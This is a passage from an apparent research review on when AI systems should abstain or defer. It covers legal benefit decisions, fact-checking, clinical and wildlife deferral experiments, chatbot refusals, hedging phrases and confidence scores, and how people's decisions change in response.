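A system may find the right law and still lack a fact about the case. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with the Colorado department that handles unemployment benefits. In one of their examples, a worker quit after a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The worker may qualify for benefits if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected to it. The case description includes the local pay rate and the employer's reason for the cut, but not whether the worker objected.

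The researchers wrote 250 questions and withheld critical facts from 56% of them. They gave four commercial systems the same statutes and official guidance. On the incomplete questions, the systems withheld a decision only 15% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete questions, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

The instructions contributed to this result because they called for a "clear determination" and did not include the option of withholding one. The researchers then added detailed instructions to reply "Inconclusive" when critical facts were missing. Their own method, SPEC, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

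| System | Complete cases correct, before and after | Incomplete cases correct, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% → 90% | 8% → 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% → 88% | 15% → 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% → 68% | 30% → 90% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% |

The instructions helped every system with incomplete cases, but GPT 5.2 then withheld many decisions it could have made. Its accuracy on complete cases fell by 17 percentage points.

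SPEC separates the search for missing facts from the decision. The first step extracts a checklist of requirements from the official guidance. The second compares each requirement with the stated facts and either quotes the relevant words or marks the requirement as unaddressed. The third reviews this work and determines which unaddressed requirements could change the outcome. The system makes a decision only if none of them could, and otherwise lists the facts it needs. Merging all three steps into one lowered accuracy on incomplete cases from 89% to 75%.

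Like the Dutch police system, SPEC distinguishes facts that could change the result from those that could not. The police system can prove which facts matter because its dimensions and past cases are fixed. SPEC uses a language model to read the guidance, so it can omit a requirement or add one that doesn't apply.

The score also measures only whether SPEC recognised that a case was incomplete, not whether it named the right missing fact. The cases were simpler than many real ones because the researchers made them incomplete by deleting facts, whereas real files also contain vague statements and facts whose relevance is disputed. SPEC's lead over ordinary instructions is large enough to take seriously, but an agency should test SPEC on real files before using it.

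### How much proof is enough?

A system that requires more proof will make fewer unsupported claims but may reject good evidence. In Pavlíček and colleagues' main test, the system checked 293 claims against small collections of relevant passages. It answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the reference labels marked as supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, it had all the evidence the human annotators had used.

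The model itself abstained in 15 of the 33 cases, apparently because it required more explicit proof than the annotators did. For example, it did not reject the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film when given a passage describing it as science fiction. This was defensible, since a film can be both. In other cases, it did not divide one stated number by another to check a percentage. The researchers inferred the stricter standard from inspecting the cases with help from another AI model. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the standard of proof.

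In the other 18 cases, the model gave a verdict and the program rejected it. The program accepted a verdict only if the model had also marked, with enough confidence, a passage as supporting it. If a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", the program also checked whether the passages showed who had said what, and when.

This second check withheld ten verdicts, seven of which matched the reference label. One was for the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", where the program misread "states" as a verb of speaking. Another was for the claim that Milwaukee County had declared its first coronavirus case by a certain date. The model had correctly rejected that claim based on a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered the check.

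Overall, the program's checks reduced the number of correct verdicts from 220 to 215, but this count treats a needless abstention and a false verdict as equally bad. Of the 24 verdicts the checks withheld, only 10 (42%) were right, so withholding them was the right choice under Chow's rule with the earlier 80% threshold. Even the check for reported speech would be justified at that threshold, because 70% of the verdicts it withheld were right, but it would be too strict at a threshold of 50%.

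The best standard also depends on the model. When ten models judged the same passages, they failed to reach a definite verdict on 8% to 38% of the claims that had one. Larger models were not consistently more decisive. Depending on the model, the program's checks added up to four correct verdicts or removed up to 15, so a developer who changes the model should test the checks again.

### What to put in place of an answer

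Suppose a court clerk asks whether a judge can excuse Ms Lee, a potential juror who knows the accused. The system finds the passage that allows a judge to excuse a potential juror who cannot consider the case impartially. The messages below and the passage about witnesses are invented.

| Type of message | Example | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare abstention | "I can't answer that." | The clerk doesn't know what to do next |
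| Reason | "The passages I found don't settle this." | The stated reason may be wrong or too vague |
| Missing fact | "Can Ms Lee consider the case impartially?" | The fact may be irrelevant, or others may also be missing |
| Nearest source and its difference | "The nearest passage covers jurors who know a witness. Ms Lee knows the accused." | The clerk may apply the passage anyway |
| Narrower supported answer | "The court may excuse her if it is satisfied that she can't be impartial." | The clerk may overlook the condition |

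If the sources support a narrower answer, that is usually best, because it gives the clerk something to use and a passage to check. Here the system could combine it with the question about impartiality. The system has to keep the condition, though, because "Yes, the judge can excuse her" goes further than the passage supports, even with the same citation.

When the sources do not support a useful answer, naming the missing fact helps most if the user can supply it. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether police may share data. If no rule applies, the system asks the user for the information most likely to lead to a decision. If rules contradict each other, it refers the conflict to an expert, because the most likely cause is a badly encoded rule or a missing exception, which more facts from the user would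 not fix.

Citing the nearest source is more useful when the law or the documents don't answer the question. A lawyer can judge whether a difference matters, for example between a witness and the accused, and may find a better source by following the citation. The system must state the difference accurately, which is easier if it compares cases on fixed dimensions than if it describes the difference in free text.

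If a system does more than decline to answer, what it adds can also be unsupported. Shanivendra's system may show the closest passages and explain why they are insufficient. But it decides whether to answer only by comparing a similarity score with a threshold, and the score doesn't show what the passages lack. If a language model writes the explanation afterwards, it may make up a reason. Even Abstain-R1, which was trained to explain its abstentions, sometimes got the reason wrong.

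The wording also has to match what the system searched. A log can confirm the statement "I found no rule requiring the judge to excuse her." Ten passages can rarely support "No rule requires it," because that is a claim about the whole of the law. The first wording was appropriate for Schwartz's question about tolling.

### When an abstention needs its own explanation

How a system abstains affects what it has to explain. Schuster calls a rejector "attached" if it acts before or after the predictor, and calls abstention "merged" if "I don't know" is one of the predictor's own outputs.

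The tax system's similarity gate acts before an answer is generated, so there is no withheld answer to explain. The system can briefly explain that no passage was similar enough to the question. The user can then reword the question or search elsewhere.

Pavlíček and colleagues' checks run after the system has reached a verdict, so they can hide it. In the Milwaukee case, "not enough information" would mislead a user, because the system had found a passage and used it correctly. The system should instead tell the user that an automatic check withheld a verdict, name the check and link to the passage. Someone could then notice that the word "declared" had triggered the check by mistake.

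When a system uses the same abstention output for different reasons, even its developer may not know which reason applied. Schuster describes training a dog classifier with an extra "abstention" label for unsuitable pictures. That label could apply both to a cat, which is outside the classifier's task, and to a blurred dog, which calls for a sharper picture. The fixed refusal that Mishra and colleagues' models learned also doesn't give a reason by itself. Their models also write a label for each passage, which would show a user whether the search found nothing relevant or only partial support. The models generate these labels too, so users should check them against the passages.

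A bare abstention is enough when the reason would not change what anyone does next. If someone asks the tax system for a football score, it only needs to reply that it covers tax documents. The worker who quit over a pay cut needs to know why the system can't answer. If the file doesn't show an objection, the worker can send the email in which they objected. If the guidance is unclear about what counts as an unreasonable cut, more documents may not help, and an official has to decide.

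## What do people do when the system withholds its advice?

When a system abstains, somebody else usually has to make the decision. Whether abstaining improves the outcome depends on what that person does next, which researchers have often assumed instead of observed.

A typical simulation starts with past cases that people decided without AI. Researchers run the model on these cases and use the original human decision whenever it abstains. Suppose the model answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 760 right. If clinicians originally got 140 of the other 200 right, the simulated team gets 900 right, or 90%.

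This assumes that people decide a withheld case just as they would if there were no AI. But the abstention itself may suggest to them that the case is hard or that the system found nothing wrong. The team's accuracy is 88% if clinicians who see the notice get only 120 of the 200 withheld cases right, and 92% if the notice makes them more careful and they get 160 right.

### Wildlife photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested people's reactions using pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Heat and wind often trigger these cameras, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. The system sorted pictures into "animal" and "no animal" and deferred the 1% with the least decisive scores to people. This would leave people about 1,000 pictures a month to check instead of 109,000.

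In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred pictures, 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right about exactly half.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deferral not announced | 58.4% correct | about 56.5% correct |
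| Deferral announced | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

The right-hand column follows from the averages in the paper. Announcing the deferral raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and showing the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Both effects were statistically significant. The best option was therefore to announce the deferral and hide the prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took the notice to mean the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but did not measure how long people looked at the pictures.

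Showing the predictions did more harm than good because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. When participants saw no message, they agreed with the model on about 70% of the pictures it got right and 45% of those it got wrong. A wrong prediction could therefore mislead more participants than a right one could correct. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 where it was wrong.

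The experiment's even split between right and wrong predictions makes the harm look larger than it would be in normal use. In the full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of the deferred pictures. With that mix, the same gains and losses would give a drop of about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

The pictures without a message are also an imperfect substitute for work without AI, because all participants had practised with the model's help and kept seeing its messages on other pictures. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of the notice than about the assumption behind simulations. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would appear with other data, uses or levels of expertise.

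### Laptops and jackets

When a system withholds a suggestion, users also lose the benefit of a correct one. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) compared the two effects in a study with 108 valid participants. Participants read phrases written by shoppers and decided whether each described a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

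All participants received correct suggestions for the clear phrases. For the ambiguous ones, one group received correct suggestions, another received wrong ones, and a third received none. Accuracy on the ambiguous phrases was 76% with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. The group that received wrong suggestions was significantly less accurate than each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

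These figures give a rough threshold for abstaining. If a share r of the suggestions is right, showing them gives an accuracy of

76r + 42(1 − r),

which exceeds 69 only if r is above 79%. The calculation assumes that people would react in the same way to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, which the study did not test.

Participants were often unaware of the influence. In the group with wrong suggestions, 56% reported that the suggestions had not affected their decisions. The three groups also gave the software similar ratings for performance, competence and trustworthiness, so a company that relied on such ratings could miss the harm. There was no sign that abstention damaged the software's reputation, which is encouraging, but groups of about 36 people are too small to rule out a modest effect.

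Because everyone had the software, the study cannot show whether people who received no suggestion decided as they would have without AI.

### Clinicians and partly withheld predictions

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the simulation assumption more directly, with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which usually comes from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient may have several of these or none. For each cause, the clinicians estimated how likely it was and decided whether to give the standard treatment, which is antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

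Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for each cause. Three of the six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked for withholding. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked ones. The second group could still see the other predictions for that patient.

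The table covers only decisions where the researchers had marked the prediction. A false negative is a condition the clinician missed or left untreated, and a false positive is an unnecessary treatment or a wrong diagnosis.

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
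| Treatment: false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Showing the mostly wrong predictions significantly reduced treatment accuracy, from 62% without AI to 50%. When the predictions were withheld, accuracy was 55%. The difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either a full recovery or a substantial loss. Jabbour and colleagues compared both AI groups with the cases without AI but report no significance test for the difference between 50% and 55%.

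When the system withheld its predictions, clinicians left 42% of the conditions that needed treatment untreated, significantly more than the 31% without AI. Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the unnecessary treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but none of the missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients.

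The results for diagnosis look better. Clinicians missed more conditions than without AI but also made fewer false-positive diagnoses, so their accuracy returned almost to its original level. Neither change was significant. Diagnostic accuracy was the study's preregistered main outcome. The undertreatment result is a serious warning, but it would be more convincing if a new study preregistered undertreatment as its main outcome and found the same.

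The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. The system withheld every prediction they classed as inaccurate and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of the withheld predictions. A hospital could not do this with a new patient, whose diagnosis is not yet known, so a real selector would withhold more correct predictions and let some wrong ones through. The design separates clinicians' reactions from the quality of the selector, but it does not show how well a real system would work.

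The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice could have changed the later decisions, and no group continued without AI for comparison. This is less of a problem when comparing the two AI groups with each other, because both followed the same order.

The predictions that remained visible helped. For those decisions, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group that had some predictions withheld. A hospital would have to weigh this gain against any harm from the abstentions.

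### An illustration with 300 decisions

If a system withheld its predictions for 300 treatment decisions like those in the study, clinicians would be expected to get 62% right, based on a simulation that uses their earlier work. The table compares this with the observed rates and makes the same comparison for 300 diagnoses.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
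| If clinicians behaved as without AI | 186 | 189 |
| At the observed rate with predictions withheld | 165 | 186 |
| If clinicians saw the predictions | 150 | 159 |

Under the simulation's assumption, withholding would add 36 correct treatment decisions compared with showing the predictions. At the observed rates it adds 15, so the simulation would more than double the benefit. For diagnosis, the corresponding figures are 30 and 27. The assumption was therefore nearly right for diagnosis but possibly quite wrong for treatment, even though the same clinicians made both decisions about the same patients.

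The shortfall of 21 correct treatment decisions is only an estimate, because the underlying difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, systems that learn when to defer would also hand too many cases to people, because they would expect people to be 62% accurate when they are actually 55% accurate.

### Training and earlier experience

Jabbour and colleagues also found that physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose training is shorter than physicians', lost 18 percentage points of treatment accuracy when they saw the marked predictions and regained 13 when the predictions were withheld. Physicians lost 10 points and regained only 2. Both groups left more conditions untreated than they had without AI, by 10 and 11 points respectively.

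Earlier experience with clinical decision support tools seemed to matter more for undertreatment. When the system withheld predictions, false negatives rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who reported never having used such a tool, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Treatment accuracy in the experienced group also returned to its level without AI.

Experienced users may have learned that getting no advice from a tool doesn't rule out a disease. However, they were also older and more likely to be male and physicians. Being a physician probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since physicians as a group had an 11-point rise in false negatives. The question also asked about decision support tools in general, including those that don't use AI. The researchers didn't test these comparisons for significance because the groups were too small, so the results are mainly useful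 for planning further studies.

### Advice after an abstention

Abstentions may also change how people use later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Participants first chose an option, then saw the AI's message and could change their choice. They never learned which choices were right.

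One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was "judged to be beneficial". Between the third and sixth decisions, this group twice saw "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Self-rated financial expertise | Advice every time | Advice withheld twice |
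| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 30% of participants | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

Acceptance rose by 15.1 percentage points among self-perceived experts and fell by 5.3 points among the others. The fall was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was. The changes almost exactly cancel when weighted by group size, so a company that tested such a system on all its users together could easily conclude that abstention made no difference.

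The abstentions were random, despite what participants had learned about them, and the AI always recommended one of each problem's two good options. Filtering out bad advice therefore could not have made participants more receptive. This design isolates people's reactions to a selective adviser, but a real system that withholds its worst advice might produce an additional benefit.

The study's design also limits what can be concluded from the acceptance rates. When a participant had already chosen one good option, the AI recommended the other, so rejecting the advice did no harm. Since the advice was never wrong, the study cannot show whether the self-perceived experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

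Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often these experts accepted advice, more than it increased their acceptance. When their first choice was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, while acceptance among those who experienced abstentions rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The later difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the first group's decline was not quite significant, and the analysis used only 182 decisions.

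Wolczynski and colleagues propose that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement, because they must keep comparing it with the AI's. On a five-point scale, self-perceived experts reported an average burden of 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with abstentions. The other participants averaged 2.81 in both conditions.

A statistical analysis attributed 2.3 percentage points of the 15.1-point difference in acceptance to this relief. The researchers write that reduced burden accounts for the effect, partly because almost no direct effect remained in their model. But the model estimated one direct effect for everyone, so the opposite changes in the two groups would largely cancel out. Participants also reported their burden after finishing the tasks, so how they had used the advice could have influenced their answers. Reduced burden is a plausible contributor, but most of the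 difference remains unexplained.

In an exploratory analysis, abstention improved the accuracy of final choices significantly more for self-perceived experts than for other participants. This would be expected if people accept more advice when it is always good. Actual skill, measured by how often participants' first choices were right, did not predict how they reacted to abstention. To identify who benefits, a system would therefore have to ask users how expert they feel.

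### Refusals from a chatbot

When a chatbot refuses to answer, the user often has no decision to make, so researchers have mostly studied whether users find refusals acceptable. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with correct and false answers. Each of the 599 participants rated 18 responses to general questions about subjects such as health and law. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the responses were refusals, and the rest were half correct and half false.

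People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. But they had not asked the questions for their own purposes and had nothing to lose from a false answer, whereas someone checking a medicine dose might prefer a refusal.

Some refusals included a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. These reasons correspond roughly to novelty and ambiguity. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two refusals. When there were four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not significant. Which reason the system gave made no difference.

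This supports giving reasons for occasional abstentions, but the researchers had assigned the reasons in the experiment to the questions, so they did not explain why a system had actually refused. A plausible but invented reason could therefore raise satisfaction, and a developer who measured only satisfaction would not notice that the reason was false.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing some questions makes a system's other answers more credible. Participants rated answers from systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than answers from a system that always responded. In the financial experiment, abstention likewise did not significantly raise self-perceived experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations. A developer who wants users to know that the system answers only when it has good support should probably tell them so and check that they understand.

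The refusals did not significantly lower people's overall opinion of the system. But people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. They were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so a chatbot that answered more often to please them would expose them to more errors they might not notice.

Nahar and colleagues measured opinions, not whether participants acted on the answers. Their results still matter for training because developers often use people's preferences to improve models. If raters prefer a false answer to a refusal, their ratings can reward guessing, just as benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong do.

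### Clarifying questions

A system can also postpone its answer to ask the user for more information. This may improve the answer, but it can affect how carefully the user reads it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people who planned everyday purchases, trips and other arrangements with an AI assistant.

Each participant handled three tasks. In each, the assistant had to satisfy three stated requirements, such as installing a smart lock within one week. One of its three responses met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. Half the participants received the responses directly. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

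| | No questions | Two questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a response with no error | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a response with an error | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Participants who had answered questions accepted more of both the good and the faulty responses. All three differences in the table were significant. These participants also felt that the assistant had understood them better, although their general trust in it did not change. They described the planted error in 30% of the faulty responses, compared with 38% in the other group, but this difference was not significant.

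The questions seem to have made people less careful, especially about the subjects they covered. Participants who answered questions accepted 60% of responses when the error concerned a subject the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned another subject. For example, someone who had answered that they wanted to install the lock themselves might receive a plan that respected this choice but missed the deadline because it allowed two weeks for delivery.

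Whether the higher acceptance helps depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If accepting a good response and rejecting a faulty one count equally, the questions increase the number of correct decisions as long as fewer than about 54% of responses are faulty. In the experiment, two thirds were faulty. With a more reliable assistant, the questions could do more good than harm, unless accepting an error is much worse than making a needless revision. The calculation is rough because some people who rejected good responses simply preferred another option.

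The cause is also harder to identify because the assistant used people's replies to tailor its responses, so participants who had answered questions received plans that suited them better. Zheng and colleagues did not test the questions and the tailoring separately. The assistant also asked about preferences, whereas a system that abstains for lack of evidence would ask for a missing fact. A benefits office's question about whether a worker objected to a pay cut might have the same effect on how carefully people check the decision, but it would need its own test.

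### Why the results differ

A deferral notice improved people's decisions in the wildlife experiment but may have led to more untreated conditions in the clinical one. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The table shows what people saw when the system gave no answer and what they had learned about it.

| Study | Notice | What people had learned | Other predictions visible for the same case |
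| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bondi and colleagues | The model deferred | The system passes some pictures to people | None |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | No suggestion for this phrase | The software could not reach a final decision on some phrases | None |
| Jabbour and colleagues | The model defers to you | The model may or may not suspect the condition | Usually one or two |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | No advice available | The AI advises when its input is likely to help | None |

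Partial withholding is probably the most important difference. In the wildlife experiment, each picture had one question, so when the AI deferred and hid its prediction, people saw nothing from it that could influence their answer. A clinician, by contrast, might see a high score for heart failure, a low score for COPD and a deferral on pneumonia. Heart failure already explains the patient's breathlessness, so the clinician may treat it and stop looking for other causes. Jabbour and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the visible predictions come to mind more easily and so seem more likely. This would fit the rise in missed conditions, but a direct test would need to compare partial with full withholding on the same patients.

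The effect may also depend on the task. If a notice mainly makes people try harder, it should help most where extra effort can reveal something new. Looking longer at a photograph gives a person a better chance of spotting an animal on the horizon, but a clinician who thinks longer about an unclear chest X-ray may have nothing further to find without another test. In the clinical study, average difficulty ratings rose slightly when the system withheld predictions, from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 on a four-point scale, but accuracy did not improve.

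The findings on expertise are less consistent, partly because the studies measured different outcomes and different kinds of expertise. Clinicians with less medical training recovered more accuracy when the system withheld bad predictions. In the financial experiment, people who considered themselves experts became more willing to accept later advice. These results can both be true, since a person may follow bad predictions less often when they are hidden and still want advice on the next case.

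Wording is the easiest factor to change, but none of these studies compared different notices for the same withheld prediction. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the disease, and could not continue until they chose the right answer, yet undertreatment still rose. One explanation before the first case may not be enough for someone who later sees two scores with the third missing. The notice itself could state which decision remains open, for example "No prediction for pneumonia. Please assess it separately." To test this, researchers could randomly give clinicians that notice, the original notice or no AI, and mix the three kinds of case so that none always comes first.

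## Does stated uncertainty change how much people rely on an answer?

A system can give a doubtful answer with an uncertainty signal instead of withholding it, leaving the user to decide whether to accept it. Researchers often measure the signal's effect by agreement, the share of answers that people accept, but lower agreement does not mean that people rely on the system more appropriately.

### The test for appropriate reliance

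Suppose a system gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Appropriate reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No signal | 80 | 60 | 70% | 60% |
| The same warning on every answer | 60 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| A signal mainly on wrong answers | 75 | 25 | 50% | 75% |

The blanket warning and the selective signal both lower agreement from 70% to 50%, so an experimenter who reported only agreement could not distinguish them. The blanket warning makes people reject 20 more wrong answers and 20 more right ones, so they make as many appropriate decisions as before. Only the selective signal helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

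A fair test therefore needs separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. If a share r of the answers is right, and people accept a share a of the right ones and a share w of the wrong ones, then

appropriate reliance = r · a + (1 − r)(1 − w).

The result depends on how often the system is right. Many experiments make about half of the answers wrong, which favours warnings. If 90% of the answers were right and people behaved as in the table, appropriate reliance would be 76% with no signal, 60% with the blanket warning and 75% with the selective signal. Even the selective signal would cause slightly more mistakes than it prevented. The signal would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did at least 30% more harm than rejecting a right one, as it easily could with a medicine dose.

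### First-person and impersonal hedges

In the best-known experiment on hedges, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. Some participants saw answers with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", some saw answers with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but...", and some saw answers without one.

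The first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") lowered people's confidence in the system and their agreement with its answers, and it made their own answers more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. The impersonal hedge ("it's not clear") had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the first-person hedge works better, because two effects can be nearly the same size even when only one is significant.

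The experiment was preregistered and measured accuracy as well as agreement, so it is good evidence that a hedge can improve decisions. But small changes in wording may matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a given phrase.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
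| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People clearly distinguish doubt from certainty, but the finer differences between phrases are less reliable. Every rate in the results is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may come from only four judgements. Phrases in the middle of the scale are still a problem for developers, because a model that uses "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" interchangeably could get very different reactions to answers that are equally likely to be right.

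### What readers infer from an explanation

Most chatbot answers contain no hedge or confidence score, so readers have to judge them by their content and tone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgements with the models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities. Across the experiments, 301 people each read answers to 40 questions, along with the model's explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

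The table gives the AUROC for both, where chance is 50%.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers of its ordinary explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 78.1% | 59.2% |

The models' token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

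In a second round, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations at three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") and three lengths. Readers' confidence closely matched the confidence of the wording. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC averaged 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only a line such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]." If a developer adds a short hedge to a long explanation, the length may offset part of the hedge's effect.

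Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants had seen the three levels of stated confidence at random, so the researchers chose two cut-offs for the model's confidence and kept only the ratings where the wording fit: "not sure" below the lower cut-off, "somewhat sure" between the two, and "sure" above the upper one. In this filtered data, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers of the ordinary explanations.

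No participant used a system whose hedges matched its confidence. Users might react more strongly than the participants did if they learned that "not sure" usually preceded an error, or might start to ignore the phrase if they saw it constantly.

The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve in the filtered data. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. If the other three options were equally likely to be correct, switching at random would have been right only about 20% of the time. The participants therefore knew something about these questions, but they would still have done better to keep the model's doubtful answer.

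An uncertainty signal improves a decision only if the user has something better to do than accept the answer, such as look it up, ask a colleague or leave the question open. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the user the right one, but with four options it still leaves three. The participants could not look up the answer, ask a colleague or leave the question open, whereas a lawyer who reads "I can cite no decision on this" can search a case database.

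### Confidence scores

A numerical confidence score is more precise than "pretty sure", but it does not always improve people's decisions. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. When answers had similar scores, people could not tell which were right.

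Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to help users. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated system with a 25% error rate. To reduce that rate to 5% by dropping its least confident answers, the system would have to discard more than half of its valid ones. A user who decides which answers to trust by their scores faces the same trade-off.

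Many systems are also overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Their 200 participants watched moving dots of different colours for one second, then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time.

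| Meaning of the scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher scores for wrong answers) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence well. They accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. By then they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious. People found it much harder to adjust to reversed confidence scores, and 44% of that group failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

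Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that turns the stated confidence c into the person's own estimate v that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + m · log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's baseline trust and m is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. On average, b started at about 0.60 and m at about 0.69. With these values, a person would treat a stated 50% as 65%, 90% as 89% and 10% as 29%, so new users would overtrust low scores in particular. After each answer, b and m change in proportion to the error in the person's estimate. If the person expected the AI to be right and it was wrong, b falls, and m also falls if the score was high. When the scores are reversed, m has to fall below zero for the person to interpret them correctly, but many participants only learned to ignore them.

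These results are encouraging but come from unusually easy conditions. The scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, so an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Real signals are much weaker. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* cites an average AUROC of 79% for semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among a model's sampled answers. If those scores had bell-shaped distributions like the ones in the experiment and half of the answers were wrong, an ideal observer would judge only about 72% correctly. The participants also got feedback within seconds of every answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal time limit may not find out for months, if ever, whether the answer was right.

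### What people think "85% confident" means

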